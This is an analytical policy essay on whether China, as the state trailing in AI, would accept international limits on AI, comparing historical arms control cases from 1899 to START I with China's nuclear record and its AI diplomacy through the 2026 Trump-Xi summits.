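| Mutual no first use | Proposed in 1994 and 2024 | Would cost little, since it already has this policy |
| Halt in making material for bombs | Supports negotiations, on conditions | Would preserve the larger American and Russian stocks |
| Three-way limits on arsenals | Refused from 2019 on | Depends on terms that nobody has settled |

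In most of these cases, China accepts limits that don't affect its own plans or that restrict the leading states more, and refuses limits that would keep it behind in something it still wants to build. A promise of no first use, for example, would restrict the United States much more than China, because Washington has long kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first to defend its allies.

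China has committed itself to very little in supporting an end to the production of bomb material, though that support may look like an exception. *Nuclear weapons of China* says China probably stopped making weapons-grade material in 1990 but has never formally promised not to resume. It also insists on negotiating in a Geneva conference where any member can block progress and the talks have been stuck for decades.

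Inspection alone doesn't explain the pattern, because inspectors from the chemical weapons organisation had visited Chinese sites 701 times by the end of 2024, according to the white paper. A state that has given up a weapon has no secret force for inspectors to expose, whereas a count of China's warheads would carry the risk that Coe and Vaynman described. If China applied this distinction to AI, it might be more willing to let inspectors confirm a ban than count its chips.

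China's rejection of three-way talks is the least conclusive of the refusals, because China turned them down before seeing any terms. An equal ceiling might have suited it. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* cites Lewis's point that China is unlikely to exceed 700 deployed missiles and bombers, the US-Russian limit in New START, even if it loads every launcher it has. TAG24 reports that China has about 550 launchers. China could accept that limit, keep expanding its arsenal and gain some protection against an American build-up.

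Beijing has not proposed equal ceilings, which counts against the argument that a trailing state should welcome them. It may not want verification like New START's, which relied on inspectors and regular exchanges of data. Washington also has a reason not to offer equal ceilings. If the United States, Russia and China each had 700 launchers, the United States would face 1,400 belonging to two possible enemies. An AI agreement between two states would not have that problem.

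### The view that arms control protects the strong

McGuire reports that the Chinese military views arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages. This view fits much of what Chinese diplomats have said since 1963. The strategists who blame arms control for part of the Soviet decline can point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

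The argument is a weak explanation of Soviet decline. The missiles that Moscow gave up had done nothing to help its economy, and the same treaty removed American missiles in Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. But the argument can still guide policy even if it is wrong. An officer who believes it would warn against a limit on AI even on equal terms, because he would expect Washington to use the negotiations to extract more.

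The white paper, by contrast, criticises the United States for withdrawing from those same US-Soviet treaties, the missile treaty and the 1972 treaty on missile defence, and says that this damaged global stability. Both treaties restricted the United States but not China, which was free to build the kinds of missile that Washington and Moscow had banned. Chinese officials seem to object to limits on China more than to arms control in general. The military view is one strand of Chinese thinking, and Beijing has joined several treaties when the terms suited it.

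Another explanation for China's reluctance, from McGuire, is that it never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington and Moscow signed their first agreements nine months after that crisis. But in 1969 Chinese leaders feared a Soviet nuclear attack enough to leave Beijing, and they did not turn to arms control afterwards. China had a few dozen warheads at most, and a frightened state with so few may well decide to build more. China later signed the test ban without any such crisis.

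### Whether being behind in AI would be as tolerable

China could refuse limits for decades because it could tolerate being behind. As an invented example, suppose it has 300 warheads, a tenth of them would survive a surprise attack, and 80% of those would reach their targets. China could then expect to destroy 24 targets in reply, which is enough to deter almost any government. The size of the American arsenal matters in this calculation only through its effect on how many Chinese weapons survive. Trump made the same point at the time of the Shenzhen summit when he said that a country needs only about ten weapons.

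If better American interceptors stopped nine in ten of the surviving warheads, the expected number of hits would fall to three, and China would need 2,400 warheads to get back to 24. The white paper accordingly objects strongly to Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system. A growing arsenal is compatible with China's claim to want only the minimum, because the minimum depends partly on what the United States builds.

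There is evidence that Beijing came to find its weakness less tolerable for other reasons. According to Semafor's summary of his view, Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, thinks China's nuclear build-up came largely from a belief that apparent Chinese weakness was encouraging American assertiveness. He says the broader aim was to undermine American confidence in US dominance. China pursued that aim by building more weapons instead of seeking a treaty.

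AI has no obvious equivalent of 24 surviving warheads. A Chinese model good enough to defend government networks against this year's American models may fail against next year's. Companies also compete for the same customers, and a small advantage in research could grow if AI speeds up further research. In each case, what China gets from its AI depends on how good American AI is. Being behind might still be tolerable if China's nuclear forces deterred an attack whatever happened in AI, as Fearon's argument about AGI and nuclear deterrence implies. It would be much less tolerable if American AI could help find Chinese submarines and mobile missiles, or make interceptors work far better, because the AI gap would also weaken China's deterrent.

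If Beijing came to believe that, its nuclear record would be a poor guide to its response to AI limits. China kept an adequate deterrent while refusing nuclear limits, but refusing an AI limit could leave it facing a growing danger, so it would have more reason to negotiate. It would also have more reason to reject a freeze, since permanent inferiority would be more dangerous in AI than it was in warheads. Its interest should grow most in an equal ceiling or a cut by the United States.

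China also benefited from being third. Washington and Moscow limited each other for more than forty years, and their treaties required nothing of Beijing while restricting forces that could have attacked China. Chinese diplomats could tell the two larger powers to go first because those powers already had reasons to limit each other. In AI, China is second, and no other rival is close enough to give the United States a reason to accept limits, so China will probably have to join a treaty itself if it wants one that slows American AI.

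## States that proposed or accepted limits from behind

The Soviet Union in 1964, and China for most of its time as a nuclear power, refused limits that would have kept them behind. Other trailing states proposed or signed such limits, and their decisions are the best historical support for assuming that a trailing China would want a deal. But most of these states were also short of money, and some were behind only by certain measures.

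### Russia's freeze proposal of 1899

In August 1898 the Russian foreign minister, Count Mikhail Muraviev, invited other governments to a conference on armaments on behalf of Tsar Nicholas II. Hawkins (1986), in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899*, points out that the Russians wanted only to freeze armaments at existing levels, though many people expected disarmament.

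Huntington counted Russia as a stronger power because it had the largest army in Europe, but its artillery was out of date. According to the Wairarapa Age's *New Light on the Peace Conference* (1907), Germany and France had finished equipping their armies with improved guns by Easter 1898, while Russia and Austria still had to pay for theirs. General Kuropatkin, the Russian war minister, first considered a pact with Austria alone, under which both countries would go without the new guns for ten years. The finance minister, Sergei Witte, preferred a general agreement. According to EBSCO, he thought a ten-year moratorium could bring the leading military powers down to Russia's level.

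It could not have done so in artillery, because Germany and France already had their guns. But it would have saved Russia money and kept the country from falling further behind. Kuropatkin's pact was arguably the better deal, because Austria had not bought the guns either.

Cost seems to have mattered more than the gap itself. Russia could afford the new guns, and soon bought them, but it was also paying for its expansion in the Far East. The tsar may have had another motive. He had met Jan Bloch, a Polish banker who predicted that a modern war would exhaust both sides and destroy the old European order, and the encyclopaedia entry *Hague Conferences* suggests that Bloch influenced him. A more cynical history, quoted by Econlib, describes Witte pushing both the tsar and Muraviev into the proposal.

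239 Days' *The Collapse of the Long Peace* (2021) describes delegates at The Hague who suspected that Russia had called the conference because it could not keep up. The German military delegate replied that his own country was not collapsing under the weight of its armaments, and no great power accepted Russia's proposed freeze. The conference banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years and, according to History Today's *Hague Rules OK*, ended up rewriting the laws of war. Russia's weakness gave it a reason to propose a freeze, but it also gave Germany less reason to accept one, because Russia was offering to stop a race it could not afford to continue.

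### Japan accepts 60%

Japan had more success in 1922, partly because the strongest power also wanted to stop building battleships. The United States, Britain and Japan were all building them, and American voters wanted to spend less. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, invited the naval powers to Washington and proposed that they build no capital ships, the largest warships, for ten years. The American, British and Japanese fleets would then stay in the ratio 10 to 10 to 6.

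The Japanese navy calculated that it needed at least 70% of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific, where it would fight close to home. American planners had reached much the same figure, so they insisted on 60%, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021). Under the final treaty, the United States could eventually keep 525,000 tons of capital ships and Japan 315,000. The disputed ten percentage points equaled 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

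Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, accepted the 60% ratio over the protests of his own officers. He argued that Japan needed good relations with the United States and could not afford the race. The navy was then taking about a third of the national budget. In return, he asked the Americans and British not to strengthen their bases in the western Pacific. Without stronger bases, an American fleet would have had trouble operating near Japan, so the ban partly made up for Japan's smaller fleet. Hughes gave up little by agreeing. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* explains that he expected Congress to refuse the money for such bases anyway.

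American codebreakers were also reading Tokyo's telegrams, so the Americans knew that Kato could settle for 60% if he had to. In Fearon's terms, Japan had lost its private information, so it could not bluff. A trailing state that kept its minimum terms secret might have held out for more, or might have held out too long and lost the deal.

Japan expected to fall further behind without a treaty, because American industry could build far more ships. Kato Tomosaburo saw this as a reason to sign. But his chief naval aide, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, represented those who thought war with the United States was inevitable and wanted to prepare for it as thoroughly as possible, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Washington Naval Treaty*. Kato Tomosaburo won because he was more senior and had the government behind him, but the same gap and forecast could have led Japan to refuse.

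Britain's decision suggests that its expected position mattered more than its current one. The Japanese delegation's count of existing fleets gave Britain 147 units of naval strength, the United States 100 and Japan 70.5. Britain still accepted equality with the United States, because a building race would probably have left it in third place. The treaty also left Britain free to build any number of cruisers.

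The treaty lasted until the end of 1936. Opposition in the Japanese navy grew after 1930, when a conference in London extended limits to smaller warships. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice. It then asked for an equal ceiling, as Huntington would expect from the weaker side, and walked out when the others refused. The 60% limit had protected Japan from American shipyards, and the United States could still outbuild Japan, so money and forecasts do not explain this decision well. But the officers who had always disliked the limit now had much more influence over policy.

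### Germany refuses in 1912 and accepts in 1935

Germany also trailed Britain at sea and twice considered a limit. In February 1912 the British war minister, Lord Haldane, went to Berlin to ask for a smaller or slower German naval programme. In return, Britain was willing to discuss colonial concessions and a promise not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany. Germany wanted a broader promise that Britain would stay neutral if Germany found itself at war. Britain refused because this would have left France exposed. Germany then passed a new naval law that added three battleships.

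Like Kato, the Germans wanted compensation for accepting a smaller fleet. Hughes could give Kato what he asked for and lose almost nothing, but the neutrality that Berlin wanted was worth more to Britain than a few German battleships. The gap in ships probably did not prevent agreement. A year later Admiral Tirpitz, who had built up the German fleet, said publicly that he could accept a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones. By then both governments had lost interest in a treaty.

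In June 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of Britain's total tonnage. Germany was much further behind Britain than in 1912, because the Treaty of Versailles had left it with a handful of old battleships and no submarines. The new limit was well above its existing fleet, and German shipyards were unlikely to reach it before about 1942, so the agreement would not restrict Germany's build-up for several years. Germany also gained the right to build submarines and British consent to break the Versailles terms.

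Hitler's government was rearming as fast as it could and was not worried about falling further behind. It accepted the limit in the 1935 Anglo-German Naval Agreement because the limit did not yet restrict its rearmament. In January 1939 Hitler approved plans for a much larger fleet, and in April he renounced the agreement. A trailing state's acceptance of a high ceiling is weak evidence that it will still comply when it reaches that ceiling.

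### Moscow changes its mind about missile defence

In 1967, when President Johnson was trying to prevent a race in missile defences, the Soviet Union was already building a system around Moscow and the United States had not yet deployed one. In London that February, Soviet premier Kosygin said his government had not made a final decision, but he accused the Americans of preferring offensive weapons because they were cheaper. According to a British record at the National Security Archive, he asked what kind of philosophy it was "that concerned itself with killing people in the cheapest possible way".

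At Glassboro in June, Johnson asked repeatedly when and where McNamara, his defense secretary, could meet Soviet officials. Kosygin answered that offensive weapons were the real source of tension, though he was willing to consider offensive and defensive weapons together. When McNamara said that he wanted to limit both, Kosygin returned to a speech in which McNamara had compared their costs. Two days later, Kosygin said that the Vietnam War and the Middle East had to come first. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, an American summary, describes these exchanges. In August the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, indicated that officials in Moscow had debated the question at length. He thought McNamara should have made his case to Kosygin privately rather than before a large audience, according to a record at the National Security Archive (1967).

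Five years later the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It limited each country to defending two sites, later reduced to one, and banned most new types of defence, including those based at sea, in the air or in space.

One explanation for the change is that Moscow expected to lose its lead. It had more defences in place, but American technology was better. The National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control* describes the American Nike-X design, which had a fast short-range interceptor and radars with electronically steered beams. If both countries had built large systems, the American one would probably have been more effective.

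But the American threat was shrinking when Moscow signed. Congress distrusted missile defence, and by 1970 it would fund only a few sites to protect missile silos, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. A set of American briefing notes from May 1972, *Special SALT BriefNotes*, warned that the Soviets were in full production of defensive missiles and that the United States might not find the political support for a race. Each government had some reason to think it would do worse without the treaty, because Washington was worried about getting money from Congress and Moscow was worried about American engineering.

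Soviet scientists had also lost faith in their programme. Cameron reports in *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) that an official committee had concluded by October 1967 that defending the whole country was infeasible, and that the government gave up on a large-scale system after the first round of talks in 1969. The PIR Center (2024), a Russian research institute, similarly credits American arguments with eventually persuading Soviet leaders. A state that no longer believes a weapon works gives up little by limiting it, whether it is ahead or behind. This explanation fits the dates better than fear of Nike-X alone, though American progress would still have made Moscow keener to ban the more advanced types.

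Cost was probably a secondary motive for the Soviets. *NAC ABM Briefing*, prepared for NATO in March 1967, observed that they could build their defences more slowly if they felt short of money. Poorer states can often save money this way without accepting any foreign restriction.

### Gorbachev's concessions

When Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, the Soviet economy was in trouble and President Reagan had started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defences that would include weapons in space. Over the next six years the Soviet Union signed two treaties that cut its nuclear forces, one on intermediate-range missiles and one on long-range weapons.

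#### The same offer in 1981 and 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The Soviet Union had more of them, so it destroyed more than twice as many as the United States. The treaty is therefore evidence about a state that was behind economically and in other technology, but not in the weapon being limited.

Reagan had proposed much the same ban for the longer-range missiles in 1981, and Moscow had refused. The Soviet Union would have given up hundreds of existing missiles, while the United States would have given up only planned ones. The United States began deploying those missiles in Western Europe in late 1983, so the ban was more valuable to Moscow by 1987. American pressure therefore helped directly by giving the United States something to trade. But the Soviet Union had left the talks in response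 to the first deployments, and it accepted the ban only under a new leader.

Gorbachev dropped his condition that the Americans limit SDI first and agreed to inspections that earlier Soviet leaders would have rejected. The INF Treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

#### START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) dealt with long-range missiles and bombers, of which the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal numbers. The Soviet Union had put about three-quarters of its warheads on land-based missiles, mostly in fixed silos, and American weapons were becoming accurate enough to destroy silos. Cameron cites research showing that by 1979 only about 300 of these missiles would have survived an American first strike. More accurate American missiles were on the way. When the talks opened in 1982, Moscow proposed a freeze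 on building up strategic forces and a ban on long-range cruise missiles, in which the Americans were ahead, as a state should when it expects to lose ground. Reagan, who believed the United States was behind, wanted large cuts in Soviet land-based missiles instead.

Both governments said they wanted strategic stability, a balance in which neither side would gain by striking first. Cameron argues that American officials interpreted this phrase to suit themselves, describing heavy Soviet missiles as uniquely dangerous while playing down the ability of new American weapons to destroy silos. The START I treaty, signed in 1991, largely reflected the American interpretation. Cameron judges that, of five main disputes, the United States won three, the Soviet Union won one, and the fifth ended in a compromise that favoured the Americans. Moscow kept its mobile missiles, but it cut its heaviest missiles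 from 308 to 154 and got no new limits on SDI.

START I limited each side to 6,000 warheads, but its counting rules let the United States deploy more. An American bomber with cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads even if it could carry 20, and a bomber with only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one. A Soviet analysis estimated that the United States could deploy 8,336 warheads and the Soviet Union 7,380. American officials privately expected a larger difference, about 9,500 to 7,000. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, admitted he was not sure why the Soviets had accepted the bomber rule.

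Gorbachev knew the terms were lopsided and compared the American concessions to sunflower seeds. He thought small advantages meant little as long as each country could destroy the other. In Huntington's terms, he had an absolute goal, and his remaining forces met it. He also wanted to spend less on the military, and by 1991 he was hoping for Western financial aid. The negotiators saw the cuts in silo missiles as a concession, but some Soviet officials welcomed the cuts because they wanted to replace those missiles with mobile ones that were harder to destroy.

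START I remained in force until 2009, but Russia tried to recover some of what Gorbachev had conceded. In 1991 Moscow had declared that START I would be viable only if both countries kept to the ABM Treaty (Podvig, 2000, *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*). The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 anyway. In response, Russia renounced START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. Before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russia was again asking for talks that covered missile defence.

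#### Whether American pressure caused the concessions

If American pressure caused these concessions, they are good evidence for McGuire's view that a wide and growing gap would make Beijing negotiate. Some historians think it did, because SDI showed Soviet leaders that their economy could not sustain another technological race. Others think the new policy came from changes inside the Soviet Union and that American actions had only a limited effect.

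Soviet documents give the first group some support. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the historian Sarah Paine quotes Gorbachev telling the Politburo that the Americans were counting on Soviet fear of SDI and wanted to exhaust the Soviet Union. The remark shows he recognised the pressure, but he could have said the same thing while arguing that Moscow should ignore it.

Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* draws on the papers of a senior Soviet defence official and finds that the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) made agreement harder. The Soviet Union at first accused the United States of undermining the strategic balance, and in July 1985 it approved a large programme of missile defence and space weapons of its own. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in offensive weapons, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to confine SDI research to the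 laboratory. In 1987 Soviet engineers worked out relatively cheap ways to defeat a space-based defence, including decoys and engines that would burn out sooner. Moscow then became confident enough to stop insisting on limits. According to *Physics Today*, the physicist Andrei Sakharov had publicly argued that SDI would never work, and the Soviet leadership accepted his view two weeks later.

If Podvig is right, fear of SDI made Moscow want a limit on it, which Washington refused, and Moscow agreed to the other cuts when it became less afraid. This differs from the usual account, in which a frightened trailing state gives in.

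Economic decline explains the concessions better than SDI does, though American pressure may also have contributed. Brooks and Wohlforth argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that changes in world production put more material pressure on Soviet policy than earlier scholars had thought. They are responding to scholars who mostly credit Gorbachev's new ideas. Wohlforth, as Trachtenberg reports in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, thinks Soviet leaders began to agonise over relative decline in the early 1980s, just before Gorbachev took office, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the decline from those of the change of leader. Cameron's history also fits an economic explanation, since the United States could hold out longer and Moscow conceded more as its economy got worse. But Gorbachev agreed to halve the heavy missiles in 1986, well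 before the worst of the economic crisis and while he was still trying to stop SDI.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Gap | Expected trend without a limit | Kind of limit | What the weaker side got | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1899 | Older artillery than Germany and France | Widening, unless Russia paid for new guns | Freeze | Nothing, because others refused | Never began |
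| Germany, 1912 | Second to Britain in battleships | Unclear | Smaller building programme | Talks on colonies, but no promise of neutrality | Never began |
| Japan, 1922 | About 70% of American strength, by its own count | Widening | Ratio limit of 60% | Ban on new Pacific fortifications | Until the end of 1936 |
| Germany, 1935 | Far below 35% of British tonnage | Narrowing | Ratio limit of 35% | British consent to rearm | Until April 1939 |
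| Soviet Union, ABM Treaty, 1972 | Ahead in deployed defences, behind in technology | Widening in technology | Equal ceiling | The same limits on American defences | Until 2002 |
| Soviet Union, INF Treaty, 1987 | Ahead in these missiles, behind economically | Widening economically | Ban | Removal of American missiles from Europe | Until 2019 |
| Soviet Union, START I, 1991 | Behind in accuracy, submarines and bombers | Widening | Equal ceiling, with unequal counting rules | American cuts, mobile missiles and hope of aid | Until 2009 |

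States proposed or accepted a limit in all five cases where they expected to lose ground in some important respect. Germany had no such clear expectation in 1912 and refused a limit, and in 1935 it accepted one that left it room to grow. Being behind was a much less consistent predictor. Britain was ahead when it accepted limits in 1922, and the Soviet Union had more of the missiles that the INF Treaty banned than the United States did.

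Cost is harder to separate from expectations, because a state usually expects to fall behind when it cannot afford to keep up. Cost was most clearly the motive for Russia in 1899, which could have bought the guns but wanted to spend the money elsewhere. For Japan in 1922, cost and expectations were almost the same thing. The Soviet Union in 1972 was still spending heavily on offensive missiles, so a general shortage of money does not explain why it gave up on defences.

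The pattern also has exceptions that are not in the table. Japan expected to lose ground when it left the naval treaties, and again when it chose war in 1941.

### The offers that nobody remembers

Every case here except Germany in 1912 is on the list because a state that was behind in some respect proposed or accepted a limit, so the list cannot show how often such states do so. Refused offers can also be harder to find than treaties, because a refused offer may leave only one diplomatic telegram, while a treaty leaves a text, a signing ceremony and decades of research.

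Trailing states can seem more willing to accept limits than they were if historians miss many of their refusals. Suppose, hypothetically, that they received 100 offers of a limit and accepted 10, and that historians know about all 10 treaties but only 10 of the 90 refusals. Trailing states would then seem to have accepted half the offers, when they accepted 10%.

Many offers are never made, because a government expects a refusal or cannot agree on what to propose, so nobody can say how the other side would have answered. Two examples are Kuropatkin's pact with Austria and Foy Kohler's 1967 proposal to level American and Soviet missile numbers. Historians know of both from the records of the governments that considered them. Governments that kept worse records, or have not opened their archives, may have considered many more.

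The record may also understate how willing trailing states are to accept limits and overstate how willing leading states are. When a weak state privately proposes a limit and gets no answer, the proposal leaves little trace, and the state may hide it to avoid looking weak. Historians know about the Russian proposal of 1898 because the tsar published it, but other governments may have made similar proposals in private.

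A fair test would start from a list of arms races, record for each year whether either side proposed or accepted a limit, and compare trailing states with leading and equal ones. Huntington's study comes closest because he began with races instead of treaties. He found that when one side was pulling ahead, stronger states were as likely to propose limits as weaker ones.

Comparing one state's answers at different times avoids part of the problem, because the record includes the refusal as well as the acceptance. Moscow's answers on missile defence in 1967 and 1972, and on intermediate-range missiles in 1981 and 1987, allow this comparison. But historians know to look for the earlier answers because a treaty followed, and a state that kept refusing would have attracted much less attention.

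## How China has acted on AI limits while behind

China has proposed a good deal of diplomacy on AI and accepted one or two narrow promises, but some of its meetings with other governments produced nothing. None of its published proposals or agreements up to November 2026 caps frontier training or compute.

### Proposals and talks before 2026

China came closest to proposing a limit on AI in April 2018, when it called at United Nations talks in Geneva for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. The ban would not have covered developing them, and China defined them very narrowly. Among other things, a weapon counted only if nobody could stop it once it had started, and few armies want such a weapon. China could therefore support the ban without changing its plans.

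Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls for governments to test AI systems, sort them by level of risk and keep them under human control, and it supports a United Nations institution to govern the technology. It also opposes technological monopolies and one-sided measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology, which in practice means American export controls. Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm but, as in the initiative, set no limits.

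In its initiative, Beijing therefore sought the removal of a restriction on China and did not propose a specific new one for both countries. This serves a trailing state better, because ending export controls would help China catch up without requiring any concession from it, whereas even an equal ceiling would eventually stop its progress. As long as Beijing thinks the controls might be lifted, it has little reason to offer a mutual ceiling, and Washington's decision in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to China suggested that they might be partly lifted.

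At the Geneva talks in May 2024, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about export controls. Neither side proposed a limit, and the two governments held no second round while Biden was president.

Six months later, in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that a human being must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* cites this as a precedent from when the subject came up again in 2026. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same promise, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it. In September China had declined to endorse a declaration by about 60 countries in Seoul that contained similar language, so it seems to have preferred making the promise to Washington directly.

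This is the clearest case in AI of China accepting a specific restriction that the leading state requested. But China gave up very little by agreeing, because its leadership already keeps tight control of its nuclear weapons and no inspector can check whether a launch system works as promised. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such assurances.

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based there. Much of the plan concerns data, energy, open-source software, technical standards and help for poorer countries. Its safety proposals are risk assessments and shared testing. Three days earlier the Trump administration had published its own AI plan, titled *Winning the Race*.

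### The 2026 summits

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, first in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase both governments have repeated since. Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had moved AI into a more pragmatic dialogue, but specialists on US-China technology ties in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the newly announced channels would achieve.

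The main agreement on AI came in September, from an American proposal. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that they did not discuss chip controls. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports that China's Commerce Ministry later described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, held within the regular trade talks. The Chinese side, which had spent its time in Geneva on export controls, was now willing to discuss AI risk without them.

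Beijing accepted the proposal within a week. In a text quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Chinese foreign ministry announced a "communication channel for AI incidents" and a China-US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House fact sheet, described in Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, is much the same but replaces "AI" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology in general. The American name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" therefore does not mean the two countries are discussing a ban on superintelligence.

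Neither government defined an incident or said what it would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such events. The channel might reduce the risk of a crisis but would not slow anyone's AI development.

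China's foreign ministry welcomed the AI dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" but repeated that the United Nations should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, gave a fuller account of Chinese aims in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, after speaking to people involved in the Chinese negotiations. The article listed three subjects for the November talks: a common scale of AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for China and other countries in AI governance. It said the reporting rules should have deadlines and some consequence for a government that ignored them. So someone in Beijing was considering binding commitments on sharing information, but not on the models themselves.

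Bessent had a slightly different agenda. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in command. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, likewise argued that the next subject should be what developers must do before releasing a system. A binding rule on testing would restrict developers in both countries, if only mildly, while comparing methods would not.

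Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The promise is much broader than the 2024 nuclear statement but also much vaguer, and it did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account of the meeting mentioned keeping AI under human control but not military limits. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Centrum.cz notes that Washington has also not said whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

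A strict version could work against China's military aims. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its adversaries, and human approval takes time. If Beijing agreed to a strict version in writing, that would be better evidence of its willingness to accept limits than anything it has signed on AI so far.

The dialogue promised for November was separate from the summit. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two governments had agreed to hold it on November 27. It had not taken place as of November 24, and no confirmed account of the meeting or any results has appeared since.

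| Official act | What China did | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons talks, 2018 | Proposed a limit | Use of a very narrow class of weapon |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Proposed general principles and a UN institution | Nothing specific |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Took part | Nothing |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Accepted a limit, with no inspection | Letting AI decide on nuclear use |
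| Action plan and cooperation organisation, 2025 | Proposed cooperation and a new body | Nothing specific |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Accepted an American proposal | Nothing, but may require notification |
| Military decisions, November 2026 | Accepted a limit, by Bessent's account | Undefined |

Most of these acts show only a willingness to hold talks, which is the weakest form of willingness. They provide almost no evidence about compliance, because China has made no promise on AI that an outsider could check.

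Trade may also explain the timing of the talks better than AI does. Xi faces a major party congress in 2027 and wants stable relations with Washington until then, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that Beijing urgently needs to stop a spiral of new export controls, and that Trump is its best hope of doing so. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, describes the Chinese aim in HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* as "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Any of these motives would lead China to accept an AI dialogue, whatever it thought about limits.

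### Beijing's answer to a slowdown with chip controls

In September 2026 China had a chance to respond to something like a proposed limit, although it came from a company. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. He said this would require cooperation with China. He also wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, because he thought a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous.

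Two days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said all parties should work together on AI. He added that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook full of provisions for containing China.

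Amodei's proposal resembles a freeze, or something worse for China, since the controls would keep holding back Chinese hardware while both countries slowed down. A trailing state that expected to catch up should dislike the proposal. So should one that expected to fall further behind, unless the slowdown held the leader back more than the controls held China back. Either kind of state would probably have given Beijing's answer, so it is little evidence of which kind China is.

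Guo did not reject slowing down, but he did not make the obvious counter-offer of a slowdown in return for an end to export controls. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute thinks Beijing is unsure what cooperation would look like with a country that is also restricting its access to compute. That may be right, but a government that badly wanted a limit could have suggested one. Beijing may also have seen no point in bargaining with a company that cannot lift export controls.

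Chinese officials acknowledge some danger. In an article, the head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. But the ministry focuses mainly on threats to the Chinese state, so the article does not show that Beijing shares Amodei's fears of losing control of AI.

### Chips, open models and wide use

China's actions on chips should reveal more than its statements, because chips are expensive and governments can tailor their words to the audience. In May 2024 Beijing set up its third state investment fund for the chip industry, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). When Washington warned companies in May 2025 that using Huawei's AI chips could break American rules, China's Commerce Ministry accused it of bullying and told it that "tripping others won't make you run faster", as quoted in Global Times' *China urges US to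 correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025).

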